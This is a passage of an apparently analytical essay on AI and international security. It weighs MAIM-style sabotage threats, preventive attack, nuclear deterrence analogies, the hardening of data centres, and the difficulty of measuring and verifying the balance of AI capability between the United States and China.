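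They also accuse Fearon of discounting the threat from superintelligence because it is hard to define, and reply that something can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable. This is a little unfair to Fearon, who responds to the difficulty by looking for limits and says he has no considered view on whether AI might act against humans. But the gorilla comparison weakens his list. A gorilla might correctly conclude that no human could beat it at wrestling and still fail to imagine a rifle. Physics does not obviously rule out any of the three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons.

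The state that owned the superintelligence would also be unsure whether an attack would succeed. If the system predicted success, the state's leaders would have to decide whether to trust a system they could not check. Cautious leaders would favour waiting, since an attack would risk nuclear retaliation against their cities for a gain they did not need.

The same ignorance is more dangerous when a rival is deciding whether to attack the project beforehand. In the earlier example, attacking made sense if the expected loss from losing the race was more than 100. The loss was 50 if nuclear deterrence survived and 1,000 if it failed. If the rival thinks there is a 10% chance of failure, its expected loss is 145, and it should attack. It should attack at any chance above about 5%, so Fearon would have to persuade it that he was about 95% certain to be right. A higher risk of nuclear war would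 make the attack less attractive, but showing that nuclear deterrence will probably survive may not be enough to prevent it.

### Domination without disarmament

A state could also lose its independence while its missiles still worked. Fearon argues that a nuclear power can resist coercion over its vital interests, but he accepts that a rival with better AI might seize territory of marginal value. He also expects AI to make propaganda and subversion more effective, though he thinks it fanciful that a superintelligence could make most people believe whatever its owner wanted.

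Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies might bypass nuclear weapons, but he points to the poor record of sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still cannot coerce it. The United States also did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan, despite its superior technology. These cases are good reasons to doubt that wealth or advanced weapons alone would let a state dominate its rivals. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could persuade officials or plan a campaign far better than any human government.

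North Korea also shows why a nuclear-armed state might still fear losing a race to superintelligence. Its nuclear weapons help keep its government in power, but the country remains poor and isolated, and American or Chinese leaders might find a similar position unbearable. Nuclear threats are most believable when a country's survival is plainly at stake. A rival that took over the country's markets one by one, or gradually won over its officials, might never do anything that seemed worth a nuclear war.

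## Are threats against rival AI projects deterrence or preventive attack?

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would protect it from a rival's superintelligence may try to stop the rival from building one. Supporters of MAIM describe a threat to sabotage the rival's project as deterrence, while Mazarr calls it a threat of preventive war. Either description can be accurate, depending on when the sabotage comes and what the rival has already done.

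### Deterring, compelling and attacking

A deterrent threat succeeds if the state that makes it never has to carry it out, whereas a preventive doctrine succeeds by destroying something before it becomes dangerous. If ten years pass without sabotage, a deterrent may be working, but a state that relied on preventive attack would have done nothing to stop its rival.

Suppose Southland fears that Northland will start an intelligence recursion. If Southland threatens to disable Northland's data centres if it starts one, that is deterrence. If the recursion is already running and Southland threatens to disable the data centres unless Northland stops within a month, that is what Schelling called compellence. If Southland simply disables the data centres, the attack is preventive, or preemptive if Northland was about to use its AI against Southland.

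Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence for practical reasons. A state that deters can make its threat and wait, but a state that compels has to set a deadline, because its rival could otherwise keep promising to comply later. It also has to convince the rival that the pressure will end once the rival gives in. Both are difficult with AI, because Northland could not easily prove that it had stopped its research, and Southland could not easily prove that it would make no further demands.

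In the Cuban missile crisis, one nuclear power compelled another to reverse something already under way. The United States blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it was installing there. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could confirm the removal by photographing the missiles as they left. A state that demanded an end to AI research would struggle to get comparable proof.

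Nuclear weapons do not seem to make compellence much easier. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed. The record may understate the weapons' influence, since a weak state might give in before anyone makes an open threat. But a government has little historical basis for expecting a nuclear-armed rival to shut down its most valuable research on demand.

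MAIM includes all three kinds of action. Its supporters hope that the fear of sabotage will be enough to deter rivals. If a rival races anyway, they want states to respond with gradually harsher sabotage, which is compellence, and to disable the rival's project if that fails. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "represents AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. In the usual terms of nuclear strategy, that action was preventive, because Iran had no nuclear weapon when the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025 and so could not have been about to launch a nuclear attack.

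### Why rising powers get attacked

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why rational governments might fight anyway. One reason is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. Another is that they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both reasons to AI and concludes that the inability to commit, especially, contributes to a significant risk of war before anyone reaches superintelligence.

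The commitment problem arises when one state is becoming much stronger than another. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains that both states would prefer a guarantee that the rising state will not exploit its future power, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once that state was dominant. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promise. Its rival foresees this and attacks while it is still stronger.

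A declining state therefore has reason to attack when it can get more by fighting now than its rival can credibly promise it in peace. Suppose Southland and Northland dispute territory and trade worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 later. Southland would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, and a war would cost each country 10. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to Southland.

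If Northland's AI project succeeds, Southland's chance of winning a war will fall to 20%. Northland could then get 0.8 × 90 − 10, or 62, by fighting, so it would never settle for less than 62 of the remaining 90. In peace, Southland can count on at most the other 28 plus all 10 from this year, a total of 38, so it does better to attack now. Yet a lasting division of 65 to Southland and 35 to Northland would be better for both than war, which is worth only 20 to Northland. They fight because Northland cannot commit to honouring that division later.

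The risk of war depends heavily on the size of the shift. If Southland expected its chance of winning to fall only to 50%, Northland could credibly offer it up to 65, and they could avoid war. In this example, war becomes a danger if Southland expects its chance to fall below about 44%. The cost of war matters as much. If Northland already had nuclear weapons, and attacking it would cost Southland 50 instead of 10, an attack would be worth only 20, and Southland would do better to accept its decline.

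Doubt about the shift also favours peace. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to gain one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose Southland could keep 70 if the feared shift never came. With the original cost of war, attacking would make sense only if it thought the chance of the shift was above 31%. If it gave each of the three conditions an independent 60% chance, the chance of all three would be about 22%, and Southland would wait.

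This is why promises of restraint can help even when nobody fully believes them, since they only need to reduce a rival's fear enough that it doesn't attack. But AI makes such promises unusually hard to believe, and *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons. First, a penalty large enough to bind a government today may be trivial after superintelligence has made that government far richer and stronger. Foreign governments can normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely wants restraint will leave office, and even the same president might want different things once dominance became achievable.

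Technology might provide a way around this. Delaney suggests that the United States could give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and require it to block attempts to build a successor without that rule, but doubts that the United States would constrain itself that much. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would address the underlying problem. However, the rival has to believe in the commitment before the powerful system exists, when nobody can test whether the rule would hold.

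A pause in AI research does not necessarily avoid the problem either. Powell shows that the same mechanism can cause war when states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power. In his example, the Munich crisis of 1938, Czechoslovakia could not give up territory without also giving up the means to resist the next demand. A state that leads in AI might be willing to slow down to keep the peace, but fear that its rival would catch up and then demand more. For the same reason, compelling a state to halt its research is harder than compelling it to pay a fine of equal value.

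### Attacks on nuclear programs

States have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear program and have sometimes done so. The table lists the best-known peacetime cases after the American monopoly ended in 1949, along with the attacks on Iran in 2025.

| Date | What the attacker did or considered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | The United States considered striking China's program | It held back, and China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
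| 1969 | The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites | It held back |
| 1981 | Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor | Iraq began a secret weapons program |
| 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor in Syria | Syria did not rebuild it |
| About 2009–10 | Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites | Inspectors lost track of enriched uranium |

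*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) statistically compares cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, with the many cases in which states did neither. A state was more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests diverged. These are all signs that the first state felt especially threatened.

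All three conditions apply if the United States is considering an attack on China's AI. The two countries fought in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is autocratic. If China were considering an attack on American AI, only the first two would apply, since the United States is a democracy. The finding is better evidence about which governments will consider an attack than about which will carry one out. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted cases where governments seriously considered attacking as well as cases where they attacked, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union carried out its plans against China.

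Advocates of preventive attack most often cite Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981. Iraq never acquired a nuclear weapon. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq had reached the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later, when its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

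The raid may therefore have slowed Iraq's access to one material while giving Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to build the bomb, though nobody can be sure what he would have done with the reactor intact. The attack on Syria turned out better for the attacker. Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt, and the civil war that began in 2011 left it unable to try again. Iraq is the more worrying precedent for an attack on an AI project, because a government that had treated superintelligence as one commercial hope among many might respond by making it a secret military priority.

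Stuxnet is closer to the less escalatory actions in MAIM. Outside experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which never acknowledged it. They estimate that it disabled about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. This covert sabotage did not lead to war, but it also did not bring a lasting halt to Iran's uranium enrichment.

The 2025 attacks were far larger. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, international inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much wider war. So even a successful strike on a program's buildings may need repeating, and it can leave the attacker knowing much less about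 what remains.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when these attacks took place, so they could not threaten to destroy an attacker's cities, as the United States and China can. The closest precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed rival's program is from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and still had only a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union decided against attacking. American opposition and the prospect of a long conventional war may also have influenced that decision, so it does not prove that a few warheads were enough to deter an attack.

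The Iranian comparison supports Hendrycks and Khoja by showing that states will use force to stop a technology they fear, even while others call the action illegal. Their case is weaker on whether China would bomb American data centres or the United States would bomb Chinese ones, because the comparison provides little evidence about that.

### Self-defence or aggression?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to preserve a balance of power. They argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, because it could remove the nuclear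 deterrent that protects everyone else.

The reply explains the motives behind the policy better than it defends the policy. A state that fears losing its independence has a reason to act, and may sincerely regard its action as defensive. But its rival may be just as frightened. An American company might be trying to build superintelligence because its managers fear that China will build it first, and the US government might support the company for the same reason. If each side is entitled to treat the other's defensive project as an act of war, both can claim self-defence while attacking each other.

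International law gives Hendrycks and Khoja little support at present. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack begins. They often cite an American statement about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that statement, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

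Building a dangerous technology does not meet that standard. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the only limits on how heavily a state may arm itself are those it has accepted. A state can therefore lawfully build superintelligence unless it has agreed not to. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter, although Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence.

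Some governments and lawyers accept a looser test, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack. An intelligence recursion might be such a window if it could make the rival invulnerable. However, this test still requires evidence that the rival will attack, and an AI project is evidence of growing capability but not necessarily of intent to attack. The legal argument is also weaker if a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, because that would leave time to negotiate or go to the Security Council.

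The Security Council is unlikely to authorise an attack, since the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. The law is less clear about the mildest forms of sabotage. No general treaty bans espionage, and governments disagree about when a cyberattack that breaks nothing violates another state's sovereignty. Many agree, however, that a cyberattack counts as force if its effects resemble those of a bomb. The International Court of Justice has advised that threatening force is unlawful when using it would be, so openly threatening to bomb data centres would be hard to justify even if the threat worked.

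Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms can change that quickly, but MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, so it fits the Charter more easily than MAIM does. States have attacked nuclear programs for four decades without establishing a general right to do so. When the United States bombed Iran in 2025, it relied on an existing exception, telling the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, which was already at war.

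A treaty could change more than reinterpreting existing law could. If the United States and China signed a treaty against intelligence recursions, a secret recursion would violate it, and the other side could respond with sanctions and other measures short of force. The violation wouldn't automatically give that side a right to bomb, but its threat would look less like a demand it had invented for itself. That would answer part of the objection from Rehman and colleagues.

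### How likely is an attack?

In the fullest assessment, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

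Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND paper on the same subject that says leaders would weigh four things: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The paper finds the danger of attack greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think change will be fast and the first state will keep its lead. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack if they also believed that force could save them without starting a general war.

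The finding about monopolies is awkward for MAIM, which expects a state that is behind to attack the leader. A state that already had AGI would have better evidence of what the technology could do than a state that was behind, and perhaps better means of attack. The nuclear record offers some support for expecting the leader to attack. Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, is widely thought to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and it attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran while it held this apparent monopoly. But the United States did not use its own monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, perhaps because it had few bombs and a war in Europe would have been enormously destructive.

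A second difficulty for MAIM is that it can deter only leaders who take superintelligence seriously, yet according to the RAND paper, leaders who believe in sudden and lasting AI dominance are also the most likely to attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this as a trap for people who advise governments on AI. Keeping policymakers ignorant seems crazy, but convincing them that AI will decide the fate of nations could make war more likely.

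Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly separates what AGI can do from what leaders think it can do. A government might attack because it wrongly believed a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it, or it might stay calm when it should be alarmed. In early 2026, Mazarr saw no sign that either government believed defeat was approaching. He wrote that most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which applying and spreading AI mattered as much as having the best model.

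Delaney's estimates are much less reassuring. They imply a 42% chance that China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to yield.

These figures do not necessarily contradict Burdette and Demelash, who ask about war, because Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which states already use against each other without going to war. He considers missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside present norms, and thinks a Chinese government might avoid them for fear of escalation. China seems unable to attack with long-range missiles in a way that the United States would know was not nuclear. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Limited sabotage therefore looks much more likely than a campaign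 to destroy a rival's AI industry.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a nuclear-armed state would go to war over research that looks harmless. But they suggest that if other governments could plainly see an intelligence explosion, their leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. Delaney adds that if fighting over Taiwan had already begun, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish.

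Data centres have already been attacked in a war that did not start over AI. In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted cloud services for ordinary customers. Iran was retaliating against the United States and its Gulf partners, and there is no good evidence that it meant to stop anyone from developing more powerful AI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still treated a strike for that purpose as a future possibility.

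## Should AI programs be kept vulnerable or made resilient?

Cold War theory gives a reason to protect data centres from rivals' attacks and a reason to leave them exposed. MAD was stable only if each superpower protected its retaliatory forces and left its cities open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay exposed, as the cities did. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr all want the United States to protect its AI sector, much as it protected its missile submarines.

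### The treaty that kept cities exposed

By the late 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. A country that could protect its cities this way would weaken its enemy's ability to retaliate, so the enemy would probably build more missiles. Suppose Northland wants to be able to land 100 warheads on Southland. If Southland builds 200 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping one warhead, Northland can respond by increasing its force from 100 warheads to 200. Both countries have then spent a great deal, and Southland is as exposed as before. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the understanding that defences lead to more offensive weapons was behind the ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972.

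The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two areas at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The Department of State (1972) explained in a letter recommending the treaty to Nixon that it also banned ABMs at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Because ordinary air-defence missiles might be adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles, the two governments agreed not to give them that ability or test them for it. Each would monitor the other by its own means, such as satellites, and neither would interfere with the monitoring or deliberately hide its activities. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the treaty thus left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through the other's defences.

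In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep only one defended area each. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose its missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American choice matched the theory of MAD almost exactly, because it protected the weapons needed to retaliate and left every large American city undefended. The Soviet choice fit the theory less well, but 100 interceptors could not have saved Moscow from thousands of warheads.

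It is harder to show that limiting defences restrained offensive weapons. The Soviet stockpile doubled between 1975 and 1985 while the treaty was in force, though it might have grown faster without the treaty. In December 2001 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw to develop defences against limited missile attacks, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. But NTI reports that President Putin had called the American withdrawal a mistake that did not threaten Russia, and three weeks before the treaty ended he and Bush had agreed to cut their deployed long-range warheads to 2,200 or fewer each. No immediate arms race followed, although Fearon thinks American missile defences later helped prompt Russia's nuclear torpedo. The most likely lesson is that a defence alarms a rival to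 the extent that it could stop the rival's retaliation, and the American defences of 2002 could stop very little of Russia's.

### Is a data centre a city or a submarine?

MAIM depends on every AI project staying open to sabotage. A state that fortified its data centres would take away its rivals' means of restraining it, as a nationwide missile shield would have done in the Cold War. The rivals would have to attack before the work was finished, use heavier weapons or give up their threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose fortification. Their argument treats data centres like the cities a missile shield would have protected. But when they advise building data centres far from cities, they compare them to missile silos, which the superpowers put in remote places.

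A data centre is partly like a city and partly like a missile force. Like a city, it is fixed, valuable and mostly civilian. Like a missile force, it would tempt a frightened rival to destroy it before its owner could use what it produced. But a state could save its cities by giving in to a rival, whereas giving in here would mean abandoning its bid for superintelligence. And a data centre that survives an attack does not by itself retaliate, as a submarine would. A closer match may be a factory for weapons that could disarm an enemy. By Schelling's standard, protecting such a factory would be destabilising, because it would help its owner prepare a first strike without improving its ability to retaliate.

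Most data centres are not factories of that kind, but a data centre could become one without any change to the building. The same chips might run hospital software one month and an intelligence recursion the next, and a rival that saw new concrete and air defences could not tell which use they were meant to protect. The negotiators of 1972 faced a milder version of this problem with air-defence missiles, and could partly deal with it by banning tests that satellites and radars would detect. But an AI company can protect its research just by keeping copies of its models in another building, which satellites would not detect and which the company would do anyway in case of fire.

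MAIM would also require companies to guard against theft while remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to keep model weights away from terrorists, but vetting staff and fixing software flaws would hinder saboteurs as well as thieves. Companies could secure their software while leaving their buildings exposed to missiles, but rivals would then lose the milder forms of sabotage that were supposed to come first and be left with those most likely to start a war.

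Even the advice about location depends on the aim. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because attacking those targets would then seem more likely to lead to escalation. That would use the civilians as a shield. A remote site spares civilians but makes a strike easier to contemplate, which is part of why it suits MAIM.

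### Protection, punishment and reassurance

Mueller describes three approaches to discouraging an attack on an AI program. The first, "protect and preempt", makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can intercept attackers, conceal its facilities, harden them or keep spare capacity elsewhere. The state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still target the weakest point. This approach can also include destroying the rival's means of attack, which would itself be a preventive attack.

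"Threaten and respond" relies on punishment. It may be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces, but that country has to threaten more than its rival's AI, and the threat may not deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden.

"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. For example, the United States and China might develop some AI together or open their programs to each other's scrutiny. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they keep coming and depend on good behaviour. He warns that a state's reputation changes slowly, so a rival may dismiss friendly gestures that conflict with what it already believes.

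These approaches overlap, but they also conflict. "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," Mueller writes. A rough calculation shows why. Let s be the chance that an attack stops a project, A the cost of attacking (including the risk of war) and L the attacker's loss if the project goes ahead. Attacking pays when

sL > A

Suppose a rival would lose 30 units by launching a missile strike, and hardening cuts the strike's chance of success from 80% to 20%. The loss it must fear from the AI program to justify the strike then rises from 37.5 to 150. Protection therefore prevents an attack if the feared loss lies between those figures. A rival that feared a loss of only 20 would not have attacked anyway, and one that feared a loss of 1,000 would still attack. As Mueller notes, protection is also a weak deterrent when the attacker would lose little by attacking.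 If a rival would lose only 1 unit by launching a covert cyberattack, a feared loss of more than 5 would justify it even after hardening, although four out of five attempts would fail.

Now suppose a rival expects to lose 100 if it holds back. Before the hardening, it would lose 30 by attacking and still face a 20% chance of losing 100, for a total expected loss of 50. Afterwards, its best choice is to hold back and lose the full 100. Hardening prevents the attack by making the rival worse off, so a rival that sees construction begin has a reason to strike before it ends. The same closing window can cause other preventive wars. A state can reduce the danger by hardening its data centres early, before anyone thinks they contain a project worth attacking. Reassurance would also help. If it lowered the rival's expected loss from holding back to 30, the rival would do better to hold back than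 to strike even an unprotected project.

Mueller thinks many protective measures are compatible with reassuring rivals, because they add little offensive military power. This is convincing for spare capacity in ordinary computing services and better ways to trace cyberattacks, but less so for protecting a project that might produce superintelligence. A missile shield has no offensive power either, yet Cold War strategists feared it because it could let its owner attack while protected from retaliation.

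### Surviving someone else's breakthrough

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, responds to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They think this belief is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI sector resilient and learn to quickly counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, so that it could avoid disaster however AGI developed. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

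Resilience lowers a rival's chance of stopping American AI (s in the formula above). Countermeasures lower L for the United States, because coming second would hurt less if it could still defend itself. It would then have less reason to attack a Chinese project. Neither resilience nor countermeasures do much to lower L for China. An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), makes the related objection that Beijing might read the hardening of American AI as preparation for a technological monopoly.

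The more serious objection, from the same post, is that a self-improving AI could pull ahead too fast for any country to ride out. If AI made a rival's research ten times as fast, the rival would make ten years' worth of progress in the year the United States took to develop a countermeasure. Rideout is a good strategy when the leader's advantage is modest or slow to take effect, which is also when a race is least dangerous.

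A lead in AI might not last. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should care about AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to any country that uses it, but the first country loses 40 a year to accidents. A second country that starts two years later and loses only 10 a year would catch up in total net benefits six years after the first one started. But Jackson's argument concerns futures between abundance and catastrophe. Having fewer accidents would not help the second country if the first used its two-year lead to disarm it.

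### A promise not to attack

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new products. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest, and the main danger would be a growing series of separate threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

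His plan has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Finally, it would harden its AI systems and make American society more resilient, for example by protecting infrastructure and preparing to keep services running when computer systems fail.

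A promise not to attack has one advantage over a promise not to misuse superintelligence, which is that the other side can start checking it immediately. A missile strike would be obvious, though covert sabotage might pass for an ordinary fault. But the promise is weakest when governments are most afraid, because a government that expects to lose its independence will not hold back merely because it signed an agreement. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a model in which the United States and China interact only once. Both economies would grow most if the two cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. A promise alone doesn't change those incentives, but hardening AI programs might if it made sabotage unprofitable. Mazarr's promise therefore probably needs the protection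 he proposes alongside it.

Political conditions do not favour the promise either. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* on a proposal to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. Resilience is also lagging. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

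### What each proposal would need

The three proposals disagree mainly about first-mover advantage, meaning how much a state gains by reaching very powerful AI before its rivals.

| Proposal | First-mover advantage | What companies would have to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Possibly decisive, and perhaps within months | Build in remote places, accept inspections and leave projects open to sabotage | A project escapes sabotage, or a false alarm leads to an attack |
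| Rideout | Uncertain, but dangerous if governments believe in it | Pay for protection and spare capacity | The leader improves too fast to counter, or hardening looks like a bid for dominance |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Gradual and uneven | Pay for protection while keeping up with foreign rivals | A sudden breakthrough makes governments abandon their promises |

Mueller expects powerful private companies to oppose costly resilience measures unless they see the need for them. He also thinks deliberate vulnerability would be hard to arrange, because the American AI sector is huge, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several companies. Without government pressure, companies will probably keep maintaining backups, because outages drive customers away, but they have little commercial reason to protect their facilities against missiles.

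A compromise might follow the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted where each country could put its defences. Governments could protect the data centres that serve hospitals and banks, and leave the few largest training sites exposed. Rivals could then threaten to disrupt an attempt to build superintelligence without being able to cripple the whole economy. But protected chips that normally serve hospitals could help train a forbidden model, whereas interceptors in North Dakota could not defend New York. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

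## Can rivals hold a stable balance of AI capability?

A state has to judge how far ahead or behind its rivals are, whether it protects its AI projects or leaves them exposed. Cold War governments could badly misjudge this gap and still be safe, because a nuclear balance did not have to be equal to be stable. Misjudging a balance of AI capability would probably be more dangerous, and that balance is much harder to measure.

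### Why a lopsided nuclear balance could hold

Suppose Southland has 1,000 nuclear warheads and Northland has ten times as many. Northland strikes first and destroys 70% of Southland's force. Southland still has 300 warheads, and McNamara's analysts thought 200 large ones would kill a fifth of the Soviet population. So Northland cannot use its superiority without losing its cities. Another 10,000 warheads would hardly help Northland if Southland's surviving warheads are on submarines, because Northland doesn't know where to aim. Southland could double its own force and have 600 survivors, but the first 300 would already be enough to hit Northland's largest cities.

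This balance can also hold despite large errors. If only 15% of Southland's warheads survive instead of 30%, it still has 150. If Northland's spies miscount Southland's arsenal by a few hundred, Northland should reach the same decision. The balance becomes delicate only when the surviving share gets close to zero. At 1%, Southland would have ten warheads left, and Northland might hope to shoot them down.

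Nobody has found an equivalent of those 300 warheads in AI. Suppose Southland's AI can find and repair 90% of the flaws in the software that runs its power grid. That might protect the grid well against last year's attackers but poorly against a Northland system that finds 99% of them. How much capability a state needs depends on what its rival has, so the state cannot stop at a fixed amount and feel safe.

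### What would a treaty on AI count?

Nuclear arms treaties limited objects that could be counted. The 1972 freeze covered missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, but not warheads, and both superpowers fitted several to each missile. The 1991 treaty credited each type of missile with a set number of warheads and let inspectors check those numbers. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls nuclear systems "hardware-bound, visible, and countable", whereas a developer can copy, hide or selectively disclose code.

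Chips are the closest AI equivalent to missile launchers. Governments can estimate how many chips a country makes or imports, and large data centres are hard to hide, but a chip count doesn't show what the chips are computing.

The compute used to train a model is a closer guide to its capability, at least among models of the same generation, but better training methods soon make the comparison unreliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the American company xAI used more than 80 times as much compute to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released nine months later. Kimi still scored six points higher on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one measure of capability.

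Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, measure capability more directly, but they become less useful over time. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that this well-known programming benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

An old benchmark can also make unequal models look equal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about two months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind, as CAISI (2026) reported. To combine the tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of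 success is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

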